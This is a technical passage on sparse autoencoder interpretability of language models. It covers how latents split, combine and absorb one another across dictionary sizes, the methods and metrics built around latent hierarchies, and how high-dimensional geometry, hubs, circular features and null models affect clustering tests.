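Novel latents have no equivalent in clustering. A partition covers every activation, so the members of a new cluster always come from older clusters. A novel latent may have no parent in the smaller dictionary, so its absence there is poor evidence that it is an artifact.

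Some latents may count as novel for reasons unrelated to dictionary size. SAEs of the same size that differ only in their random seed also have many unmatched latents, and stitching those from one SAE into the other might lower the error too. Repeating the test on two SAEs of equal size would show how much of the effect comes from the larger dictionary. The threshold is also a rule of thumb that Leask and colleagues set after looking at the data, using 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for a pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The share of novel latents therefore isn't comparable between the two models.

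### Why larger dictionaries combine properties

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which feature splitting doesn't explain. These latents may represent combinations of the smaller SAE's features. In the paper's example of three colours and three shapes, a small SAE uses six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger SAE has room for nine, one for each combination.

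The nine features add no information, but they have a lower sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the activation for a blue square is their sum.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Strength of each | 1 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

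In an SAE that penalises total strength, using one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square" lowers that total by 0.59 on every blue square. In an SAE that allows a fixed number of active latents, it frees one latent to rebuild something else. Either way, training favours the combinations once the dictionary is large enough to include them.

Growing the dictionary from six latents to nine therefore does not simply split each latent into finer ones. "Blue square" lies wholly inside both "blue" and "square", so it has two parents, and a diagram that allows only one would have to leave out the colours or the shapes. The "blue" and "square" latents disappear, even though the network represents both concepts exactly as before. A researcher who tracked only the "blue" latent would conclude that it failed to persist.

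The cosine between "blue square" and each of its parents is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, just above the 0.7 threshold, so it links to both. All fifteen latents then form one connected group, and stitching correctly swaps the six for the nine. But a latent for three perpendicular properties, such as "large blue square", has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with each parent, so it would be labelled novel although it contains nothing new. Adding it to the smaller SAE would show that this label is wrong, because the error would rise.

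### Meta-SAEs

If large dictionaries combine simpler parts, we should be able to separate those parts. A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

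The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary are partly sums of latents from a smaller one.

The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The researcher also chose the number of meta-latents, and a meta-SAE with 500 or 10,000 might divide the Einstein latent differently. A meta-SAE therefore relates two resolutions to each other, but its meta-latents are not necessarily more atomic than the latents it decomposes.

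### Feature absorption

Sometimes a general latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. This is called *feature absorption*. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a case that Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024, in which a latent for words starting with S failed to fire on "short", which had its own latent in the SAE.

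Absorption reduces the total strength of the active latents by the same amount as in the blue square example. Suppose the activation for a labrador is the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for what is specific to labradors. Two latents of strength 1, one for each direction, rebuild the activation at a total strength of 2. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum, it can rebuild the activation at a strength of 1.41 with the dog latent off. The nine combinations need extra latents, but absorption does not, so it can occur in a dictionary of any size that has both a general and a specific latent.

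In this example, a test text mentions dogs 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of labradors. A small SAE has a dog latent that fires on all 1,000 mentions. The table shows two larger SAEs.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the dog latent fires | 1,000 | 800 |
| Inputs on which the labrador latent fires | 200 | 200 |
| Share of labrador inputs on which the dog latent also fires | 100% | 0% |
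| Jaccard overlap with the small SAE's dog latent | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With absorption, the dog latent barely counts as persisting, and nothing in the larger dictionary's firing pattern connects labradors to dogs. If other latents also absorb the poodles and terriers, the dog latent might fire on only 300 inputs, and its overlap with the original would fall to 0.3. Its strongest examples would still all be dogs, so anyone who labeled it "dog" from those examples and used it to detect dogs would miss 70% of them.

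Looking for parents in the smaller dictionary is therefore safer than looking in the larger one. Unless the small dictionary has gaps of its own, all 200 labrador inputs activate its dog latent, whether or not the larger SAE has absorbed them.

### When an optimal dictionary must split

Feature splitting might seem to show that the network has no general concept, only the specific ones. Dorrell argues that it shows nothing of the kind, because the method would split the concept anyway. He considers an ideal dictionary that minimises

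$$\text{average of}\quad \|x-\hat x\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where the $z_i$ are the latents' strengths, none of them negative, the directions have length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. He then asks what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve.

For two latents $a$ and $c$, each of which is off on some inputs, one of his conditions comes down to this. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\bar z_c$ the average strength of $c$. Then

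$$-\cos\theta\ \text{ must lie within the range of }\ \frac{z_c}{\bar z_c}-1\ \text{ over the inputs where } a \text{ is off.}$$

If the two latents are independent, $c$ is sometimes off and sometimes strongly on while $a$ is off. For example, if $c$ fires at strength 1 on 2% of inputs, the range is −1 to 49, and every angle is allowed. But if $a$ is "dog" and $c$ is "labrador", then $c$ is always off when $a$ is off. The range is then just −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1, which means the two latents point in the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for dogs and labradors can therefore always be improved.

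Splitting and absorption can both satisfy the condition. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent for each breed, while absorption keeps the dog latent only for dogs that no other latent covers. In both cases, the latents no longer fire together, and each can be on while another is off. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the pieces is "none of the others".

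If a network represents every dog breed as a dog direction plus something specific to that breed, an ideal dictionary of its activations would still not contain both a labrador latent and a dog latent that fires on labradors. Splitting therefore occurs even when the hierarchy exists. A network that gave each breed an unrelated direction would also produce one latent per breed, so splitting isn't evidence for or against a hierarchy.

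The latents' directions can help distinguish these networks. If labradors and poodles share a dog direction and each adds its own perpendicular direction of equal length, their latents have a cosine of 0.5, compared with near 0 if the breeds have unrelated directions. A comparison with other animals is also needed, because an offset common to all animals would raise the cosine too.

The same objective explains why splitting need not end. If an input uses two latents, a single latent pointing in the direction of their sum could reconstruct it equally well. Its strength would be the length of that sum, which is never more than the two strengths added together. With unlimited latents, the ideal dictionary therefore has a separate latent for each direction from a central point to an input, except for inputs so close to that point that they need none. For real activations, this could mean nearly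 one latent per input. The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so an SAE trained on an untrained network's activations should keep splitting too.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a large enough dictionary would reach the true features, but the theory describes an ideal dictionary with a penalty on total strength, whereas real SAEs have simple encoders and many use other penalties. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may not be the best one.

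Dorrell ran the test on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data. On code and on French and German text, he found violations, often between a general latent and a specific one. These violations show that not every set of latents passes the test. They also suggest that two dictionaries should be compared on text similar to their training text, because other text can contain hierarchies that the SAE was never trained to break up.

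### Methods that keep general latents

Several newer methods try to keep "dog" and "labrador" in the same dictionary. For a stability test, it matters whether such a method finds a hierarchy in the activations or imposes one.

A *Matryoshka SAE* trains dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. Its loss adds up the errors of the reconstructions $\hat x_{1:m}$ that use only the first $m$ latents:

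$$\sum_m c_m\,\|x-\hat x_{1:m}\|^2,$$

with a weight $c_m$ for each size. The first group has to rebuild activations without help from the later ones. If "dog" is in the first group and "labrador" is in the second, a dog latent with a gap at labradors would raise the error for the first group, so training discourages the gap.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares Matryoshka SAEs, trained on Gemma-2-2B with nested sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, with a much simpler method: ranking an ordinary SAE's latents by their mean squared strength and keeping the top ones. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations better at every size, but the reduced ordinary SAEs were more interpretable.

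In both approaches, the smaller dictionary is part of the larger one, so every latent in it persists with a cosine of 1. Persistence between these sizes therefore can't count as evidence about the network. Matryoshka training also imposes an order from general to specific, but it doesn't determine which specific latent belongs to which general one, so researchers can still test for those links.

A *hierarchical SAE* builds in the links as well. In the design from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each top-level latent has a small SAE of its own:

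$$\hat x=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\Big(z_j d_j+U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j x)\Big).$$

Here $d_j$ is the top-level direction and $z_j$ is its strength. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, the small SAE activates one sub-latent, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. The architecture lets a sub-latent fire only if its parent does, so absorption between the two is impossible.

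On Gemma 2-2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one. It also showed less absorption on a first-letter test, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. When the same sentences were tested in English and French, the two languages shared on average about 3.8 of the eight strongest latents at the end of a sentence, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE. Muchane and colleagues also give convincing examples, such as a marriage latent with sub-latents for divorce and engagement. The design imposes the nesting, but it doesn't force the sub-latents to make sense as kinds of their parent.

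Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, tested a similar design on artificial kitchen scenes with known categories. They supplied labels only for broad concepts, and the method recovered ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples. For the discovered concepts that matched a known one, the average AUROC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. These averages overstate the method's performance because they exclude discovered concepts that scored below 0.7 on every known concept. Still, most of the known variants had a match, so an imposed structure can contain the right concepts.

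*Matching pursuit* instead picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and picks the next latent from what remains. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that this gave the lowest reconstruction error of six methods on all three image models, but that similar latents rarely fired together. Once the method has subtracted "labrador", little of "dog" is left to pick. The method selects latents in order for each input but doesn't link any two of them, and a hierarchy in that order might not show up in which latents fire together.

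Finally, a researcher can group the latents of a trained SAE without changing it. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for seven GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents. They linked latents by how often they fired on the same token, measured by Jaccard overlap, and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. The remaining groups became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. The method may cause part of this trend, because the cut-off for a weak link depends on the group sizes it produces.

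Some groups of latents have a meaning that no single latent captures. In a Gemma-2-2B SAE, one latent fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts, and others fire alongside it for "one of", "some of" and "all of". On "many of", the latent for "some" fires more strongly than the latent for "all", while on "almost all of", the latent for "all" fires more strongly. Researchers discover these groups rather than define them in advance, but the threshold they choose determines how large the groups are.

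But grouping latents by joint firing can't undo a clean split. If the latents for labradors and poodles never fire on the same token, their overlap is 0, no matter how similar they are. Grouping them by direction would work better in this case.

| Method | What it imposes | What a researcher can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Nested dictionaries, general latents first | Which specific latent belongs to which general one |
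| Hierarchical SAE | Every parent-child link | Whether the children are really kinds of their parent |
| Matching pursuit | An order of selection on each input | Whether general latents come before specific ones |
| Grouping latents afterwards | A similarity measure and a threshold | The groups themselves |

### Testing the hierarchies

Grandien and colleagues propose seven requirements for a hierarchy of latents and a score for each.

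| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How alike a latent's images are, with strong activations counting for more |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How alike the images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
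| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child, when any child fires |

Two of the scores are close relatives of containment. Write $A_f(x)=1$ if latent $f$ fires on input $x$, and $\mathcal C(p)$ for the children of $p$. Then

$$s_{ai}(p,c)=P\big[A_p(x)=1\mid A_c(x)=1\big],$$

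$$s_{rf}(p)=P\Big[\sum_{c\in\mathcal C(p)}A_c(x)\ge1\ \Big|\ A_p(x)=1\Big].$$

Suppose a dog latent fires on 1,000 inputs, and its two child latents, for labradors and poodles, fire on 200 and 100 of them. Activation implication is 1.0 for both children, and refinement frequency is 0.3. If the children absorb their inputs completely, both scores fall to 0. A low refinement frequency alone does not indicate a fault, since many pictures of dogs may show breeds that have no latent.

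Grandien and colleagues checked the measure of abstractness on the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By this measure, the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. They then compared six kinds of SAE on activations from three image models, giving each SAE about 6,144 latents. The hierarchical SAE has its own links. For the others, they linked a parent to a child if the parent fired on at least 90% of the child's inputs, with each input weighted by how strongly the child fired on it. These are the results for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

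| Kind of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible links, but parents and children have inconsistent strengths |
| EWG-SAE, with separate groups of latents | 974 | 3 | No better than ordinary, often slightly worse |
| Matryoshka, nested by dictionary size | 1,012 | 2 | Fires more consistently, but children are hardly more specific than parents |
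| Matryoshka, nested by number of active latents | 3,341 | 1,147 | Parents and children often fire together, over several levels |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No links |
| Hierarchical | 6,137 | 0 | Fires consistently by design, but children are almost never more specific than parents |

About a third of the ordinary SAE's latents form a hierarchy with sensible links, although nothing in its training encouraged one. This is better evidence of structure in the activations than the hierarchical SAE can provide, because that SAE has 5,776 links regardless of the activations.

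The second Matryoshka SAE has a deep hierarchy, but some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of its latents had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. One of its parents groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP's captions use "pool" for all three. The grouping reflects a real regularity in the model, but few people would call it one concept.

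The hierarchical SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained on images had 361 top-level latents, which may be too coarse to have meaningful kinds below them. This could explain why its poor result seems to contradict that of Muchane and colleagues, who used thousands of top-level latents on text. Testing several top-level sizes on the same activations would show whether size explains the difference.

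Activation implication needs careful interpretation in these comparisons because the rule for drawing links makes the score high by construction. The rule requires the parent to fire on nearly all of the child's inputs, so it also excludes from the hierarchy children that had absorbed their parent's role. When Grandien and colleagues drew links by a different similarity measure, the score was much lower. With that measure, matching pursuit did produce a hierarchy, but its activation implication was only 0.12, and just 3% of its children were more specific than their parents.

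Grandien and colleagues also found *soft absorption*, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, a dog latent might fire at 1.0 on a picture of a mongrel and 0.6 on a picture of a labrador. Activation implication would not detect this drop, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the labrador. The average conditional correlation was positive for every kind of SAE, but each kind had many parents with a negative correlation. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

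### Comparing two dictionaries of different size

A comparison between two sizes can combine these tools:

1. Train both SAEs on the same layer and text, with the same type of SAE and a similar number of latents active per input. Train at least two seeds at each size.
2. Run them on the same held-out text, similar to the training text. Set aside latents that fire too rarely to judge. Grandien and colleagues required at least 20 inputs out of 500,000.
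3. For each latent in the larger SAE, compute its cosine with every latent in the smaller one, and the share of its inputs on which each of those also fires.
4. Correct this share for chance with the usual recipe, $(\text{share}-r)/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of all inputs on which the small latent fires. For some latents, $r$ is as high as one half.
5. Label each latent using the table below, with thresholds chosen in advance.
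6. Confirm the labels by stitching, adding the novel latents and swapping the matched groups.
7. Repeat the comparison between two seeds of the same size. Only the difference between the two comparisons is due to dictionary size.

| Event | Where the latents fire | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Both latents fire on nearly the same inputs | Cosine near 1 |
| Splitting | Several large latents fire inside one small latent and together cover most of it | Each is fairly close to the small latent |
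| Composition | A large latent fires only where two or more small latents fire together | Similarly close to each of them |
| Absorption | The large counterpart of a small latent misses inputs that a narrower large latent covers | The counterpart is still close to the small latent |
| Novelty | No small latent covers the inputs much better than chance | No cosine above the threshold, and adding the latent lowers the error |

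These events can overlap. A labrador latent may be one of the pieces of "dog" and also a combination of "dog" and "yellow", so the researcher should allow a latent to have more than one label. Including an intermediate dictionary size also helps. If "dog" splits at 8,000 latents and its pieces persist at 16,000, the pieces are more credible than if they recombine at every size. For soft absorption, the researcher needs to compare how strongly matched latents activate on the same inputs, not only whether they activate.

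### Choosing the size by task

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. The case for this is strong if sparsity keeps producing new combinations as the dictionary grows, because the latents would then never settle. Small dictionaries also have gaps, so a monitor for a rare phrase may need a large SAE to have a latent for it. A monitor for base64 in general may work best with the single latent of a small SAE.

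Choosing the dictionary size requires labelled examples, and the researcher should use one set to pick the size and another to report the result. A fair comparison should also let the larger SAE use several latents together. If three latents have replaced the base64 latent, testing each one alone would make the larger dictionary look worse than it is. A monitor that fires when any of the three fires could recover the whole category.

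Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't predict which dictionary size a task needs. A good score at one size doesn't show that the network itself divides concepts at that level of detail. A claim about the network should therefore include what happens to the latent at the next smaller and larger sizes, for example: "At 12,288 latents, one latent covers base64. At 24,576, three latents cover 96% of the same inputs, and at 6,144, a latent for computer code covers them."

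## How high-dimensional activations can mislead the tests

All the tests described so far depend on distances or angles between activations. In thousands of dimensions, these can behave very differently from what a two-dimensional picture of clusters suggests, which may make real groups hard to detect and arbitrary ones look persistent.

### Distance concentration

Take two points whose $d$ coordinates are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. Their difference in each coordinate has variance 2, and the square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Over all coordinates, the squared distance has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$, a relative spread of $\sqrt{2/d}$. Taking the square root halves a small relative spread, so

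$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the distance}}{\text{mean distance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

For points drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the standard deviation of pairwise distances is roughly 22% of the mean distance at $d=10$ but only 1.5% at $d=2{,}304$, the number of dimensions in a Gemma-2-2B activation. Nearly all pairs of points are then about equally far apart, an effect called *distance concentration*.

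High dimensionality can hide well-separated groups. Suppose two clouds of activations have centres 5 units apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction.

| Squared distance | $d=10$ | $d=2{,}304$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean within a cloud | 20 | 4,608 |
| Mean between the clouds | 45 | 4,633 |
| Standard deviation within a cloud | 8.9 | 136 |

The difference between the two means is 2.8 standard deviations in ten dimensions but less than 0.2 in 2,304 dimensions. With 10,000 points, a rough calculation suggests that about a third of a point's ten nearest neighbours in 2,304 dimensions would come from the wrong cloud.

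Noise affects centroids much less because averaging cancels most of the noise in single points. Given the two true centroids, K-means would put over 99% of the points in the right cloud in either space. Single linkage, HDBSCAN and distance thresholds around single exemplars are more vulnerable to this noise. The noise may be one reason why the region means in Exemplar Partitioning detected concepts better than the exemplars did.

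When most pairwise distances are similar, their histogram has one narrow peak, and a small change in the distance threshold greatly changes how many pairs fall below it. For example, if directions were random in 2,304 dimensions, raising a cosine distance threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 would increase the share of pairs below it from about 1% to about 8%.

One check is to project the activations onto their directions of greatest variance, for example the top 20, 50 and 100, and cluster each projection. In the two-cloud example, the separation raises the variance along the line between the centres from 1 to 7.25, so the projection would keep that line. A group that differs only along a low-variance direction could still disappear, so a cluster that is missing after projection may be real.

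### Intrinsic dimension

Real activations have correlated coordinates, so their distances concentrate less than you would expect from the number of coordinates. *Intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of coordinates that specify a point with little loss of information. Activations along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the curve winds through 2,304 dimensions, and their nearest neighbours are as easy to identify as those of points on a line.

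For a Gaussian cloud with variance $\lambda_i$ along its $i$-th main direction, the calculation above gives a relative spread of about $1/\sqrt{2d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If one direction has half the variance and 2,303 others share the rest equally, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4. Distances then vary a lot, but mostly because of that one direction, which may have nothing to do with concepts. Standardising the data can stop it from dominating, but can also make the distances concentrate again.

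*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured these variances for SAE decoder directions in Gemma-2-2B. Over the 100 main directions with the largest variance, the variance fell roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. With these exponents, the formula gives an effective dimension of about 70 at layer 12 and just over 90 at the other two layers, so distances would vary by 7% to 8%. The variances of the activations themselves fell more slowly.

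This formula misses curved structure, which researchers usually measure from nearest neighbours. The TwoNN estimator, which *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) uses, takes the distance $r_{i1}$ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_{i2}$ to its second nearest. The more dimensions there are, the closer these are to each other, and the estimate is

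$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}.$$

For example, an average logarithm of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the activations for a particular task often lie on a surface with far fewer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of six models.

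These estimates also depend on how often the sample repeats each word. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested this in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They built datasets of 10,000 noun activations, ranging from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each. If each noun occurs 100 times, a point's 50 nearest neighbours can all be activations of the same noun, and an estimate based on them describes how that noun varies with context. An estimate based on 200 neighbours has to include other nouns, so it describes how nouns differ from one another. The change happened at the predicted point in all eight models they tested.

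Sampling can reverse a conclusion about which word class has the higher dimension. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but when Osman and colleagues used 25 words per class and 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension give values that are too low in high dimensions, and that the error grows with the true dimension. They also prove that the true dimension can't rise from layer to layer if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which they argue holds for most networks. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even in relative terms.

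For clustering, the distances in the sample matter more than the true dimension, so measuring the relative spread $s$ of those distances is better than relying on a published dimension. The distances are as concentrated as they would be in $1/(2s^2)$ independent Gaussian dimensions, so a spread of 10% corresponds to 50 dimensions.

### Hubs in neighbour lists

If we list the ten nearest neighbours of every activation, each activation appears in ten lists on average. In high dimensions, some activations appear in hundreds of lists and many appear in none. This unevenness is called *hubness*, and the activations that appear most often are *hubs*.

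Hubs can arise even in a cloud with no structure. In the Gaussian example, the squared distance from a point $x$ to a random other point averages $\|x\|^2+d$, so points nearer the centre are closer to the others on average. This hardly matters in few dimensions, where a point's nearest neighbours are very close to it, but in 2,304 dimensions all the points are far apart, so small differences in length determine which points are neighbours. Among 10,000 points, one that is 3% shorter than average would appear in about 90 nearest-neighbour lists, and one that is 3% longer would probably appear in none.

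A nearest-neighbour graph connects each hub to members of many categories. In Markov Stability, the random walker can leave a cluster too early through these connections. In agglomerative clustering, hubs can join two groups through short steps, and HDBSCAN may wrongly identify the centre of the cloud as a dense cluster. Because the same points are hubs at every resolution, a cluster around them can persist without representing a concept.

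To detect hubs, the researcher can plot how many lists each activation appears in and inspect the tokens with the highest counts. There are several ways to check their effect:

- **Mutual links:** connect two activations only if each is in the other's list, so that a hub has at most ten links.
- **Removal:** leave out the top 1% of hubs, repeat the analysis and see which clusters change.
- **Rescaling:** centre the activations and rescale them to unit length, which removes the differences in length that cause hubs in the Gaussian example. Without centring, activations that point along the common offset can become hubs instead.

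### Circles and other continuous structure

Some features have no natural boundaries. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B has circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

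A clustering has to cut the circle somewhere. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the best partition for $K=2$ puts three consecutive days in one cluster and four in the other, and there are seven equally good ways to do this. For $K=3$, the best partitions have clusters of two, two and three consecutive days, and there are again seven of them. For any given partition at $K=2$, only one of the seven at $K=3$ refines it. The table shows one possible result at each $K$.

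| $K$ | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 2 | Monday–Wednesday, Thursday–Sunday |
| 3 | Monday–Tuesday, Wednesday–Thursday, Friday–Sunday |
| 4 | Monday, Tuesday–Wednesday, Thursday–Friday, Saturday–Sunday |

Wednesday is clustered with Tuesday at $K=2$, with Thursday at $K=3$ and with Tuesday again at $K=4$. An annotator would probably label the Friday-to-Sunday cluster "weekend", although its boundary is arbitrary.

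In a real model, the days are spaced slightly unevenly around the circle, so one partition at each $K$ is best and may recur on every run, as with the halves of the elongated Gaussian cloud. Checking for recurrence therefore won't reveal the problem, but comparing several values of $K$ will, because the cuts between clusters move around the circle as $K$ changes. At $K=7$, each day can have its own cluster. This could be a real plateau, but it might only reflect the fact that there are seven different words.

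Projecting the members of two neighbouring clusters onto the line between their centroids helps check whether the boundary between them is real. A real boundary should appear as a gap in the middle. The seven days of the week are separate words, so there will be gaps between all of them, and the gap at the boundary has to be wider than the gaps inside each cluster.

Engels and colleagues also provide a way to find such features. They cluster the directions in an SAE's dictionary by linking those with a cosine above a threshold, then test the activations that each group of latents reconstructs. The tests ask whether a flat projection of these activations could come from something simpler than a two-dimensional feature:

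- **Mixture:** the parts occur at different times, like dog breeds. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any straight line.
- **Separable:** the parts vary independently, like latitude and longitude. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two perpendicular coordinates, over all rotations.

The days scored 0.48 on the mixture index and 0.95 bits on the separability index. They look less like a mixture and less separable than most other groups of GPT-2 latents, which suggests a single two-dimensional feature.

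The linking step works here because it joins latents through chains of neighbours, which is also why single linkage often fails elsewhere. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle have a cosine of 0.87 with their immediate neighbours and −1 with the latent opposite, but a threshold of 0.8 would link them all. K-means would split the same circle into several clusters. Reporting a circle as one category with a position along it is more accurate.

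### Several features in one activation

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions and using only a few at a time, which is called *superposition*. An activation therefore usually contains several features at once, but a partition assigns it to only one cluster, based on its strongest features.

Rumbelow's test of Exemplar Partitioning on colour prompts shows the consequence. One prompt was "40 (blue) red", where the colour in brackets is the background. At five thresholds, from coarse to fine, she compared the regions with labels for the final colour and for the pair of colours.

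| Number of regions | ARI with final colours | ARI with colour pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The 0.57 in the first row is the ARI for six groups of 50 nested perfectly inside three groups of 100, so it reflects the penalty for refinement and not any mistakes in the regions. As the threshold falls, the regions separate the six colour pairs almost perfectly and then split them further. The regions do not group the prompts by background colour at any of these thresholds.

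In another version, yellow appeared only as a background colour. A coarse threshold gave one region for red and one for blue, and a finer threshold split each region by background colour. Yellow never had its own region, even though it affected where both regions split.

Suppose the final colour has strength 2, the background has strength 1, and all the directions are perpendicular. Two prompts with the same background and different final colours have a squared distance of $2^2+2^2=8$, while two with the same final colour and different backgrounds have a squared distance of $1^2+1^2=2$. A method that joins the closest points first won't group the prompts by background, because that would mean joining prompts at squared distance 8 while separating prompts at squared distance 2.

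A persistence test would therefore miss the background colour at every resolution, even though the model represents it. This shows up as fine clusters that form a grid of combinations, such as red with blue, red with yellow and blue with yellow. The number of clusters also multiplies with each new property, as in the colour and shape example.

One check is to subtract each coarse cluster's centroid from its members and cluster the remainders, so that weaker features can affect the result. In the colour prompts, the result would be ambiguous because the background never matches the final colour. If the background directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the remainders point in six directions, 60 degrees apart, and form another circle. Adding prompts in which the two colours match, such as "40 (red) red", would fix this.

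Another option is to keep an activation's distances to several centroids. In the three-region version, Rumbelow found that the nearest region gave the final colour, the second nearest gave the background colour, and the third gave the colour missing from the prompt.

### Choosing a null model

All these problems can make clusters persist to some degree even without distinct concepts, so a researcher needs to know how much persistence to expect in that case. Researchers can estimate this with a *null model*, which involves running the whole procedure, including preparation, on data or a network that lacks the structure in question. Each null model keeps some properties of the original and removes others.

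| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the same covariance | Mean, variances, correlations, elongated shape | Gaps, dense groups, curves, unusual tails |
| Shuffled coordinates | The distribution of values in each dimension | All relationships between dimensions |
| Untrained network of the same design | The text, the tokens and the architecture | Everything learned in training |
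| Token identity alone | Which word each activation comes from | Context and everything the network computes |

To build the Gaussian null, the researcher computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations and draws

$$x^*=\mu+Lz,\qquad LL^\top=\Sigma,$$

where $z$ has independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. This reproduces the elongated cloud, so it shows how long an arbitrary cut across a long axis would persist. Beating it does not prove that there are separate groups, because a circle would beat it too.

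Li and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure clustering among SAE directions. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so they measured how far the entropy of the directions fell below that of a Gaussian. They concluded that the directions are strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers. But they report a smaller entropy gap in the middle layers, which by their definition would mean weaker clustering there.

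Shuffling coordinates means permuting the values within each dimension independently across activations. If two dimensions always rise and fall together, the original points lie along a line, but after shuffling they form a round cloud. This null is often too easy to beat, because any correlation can make the real data look more structured than the shuffled data. It is more useful for detecting clusters that depend on one dimension, because if that dimension has two separate peaks, the two groups will survive the shuffle.

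A related null shuffles labels instead of data. Li and colleagues grouped SAE latents by how often they fired in the same passages and compared these groups with groups based on the latents' directions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. This rules out chance agreement, but it doesn't show how strong the agreement is or which resolution is right.

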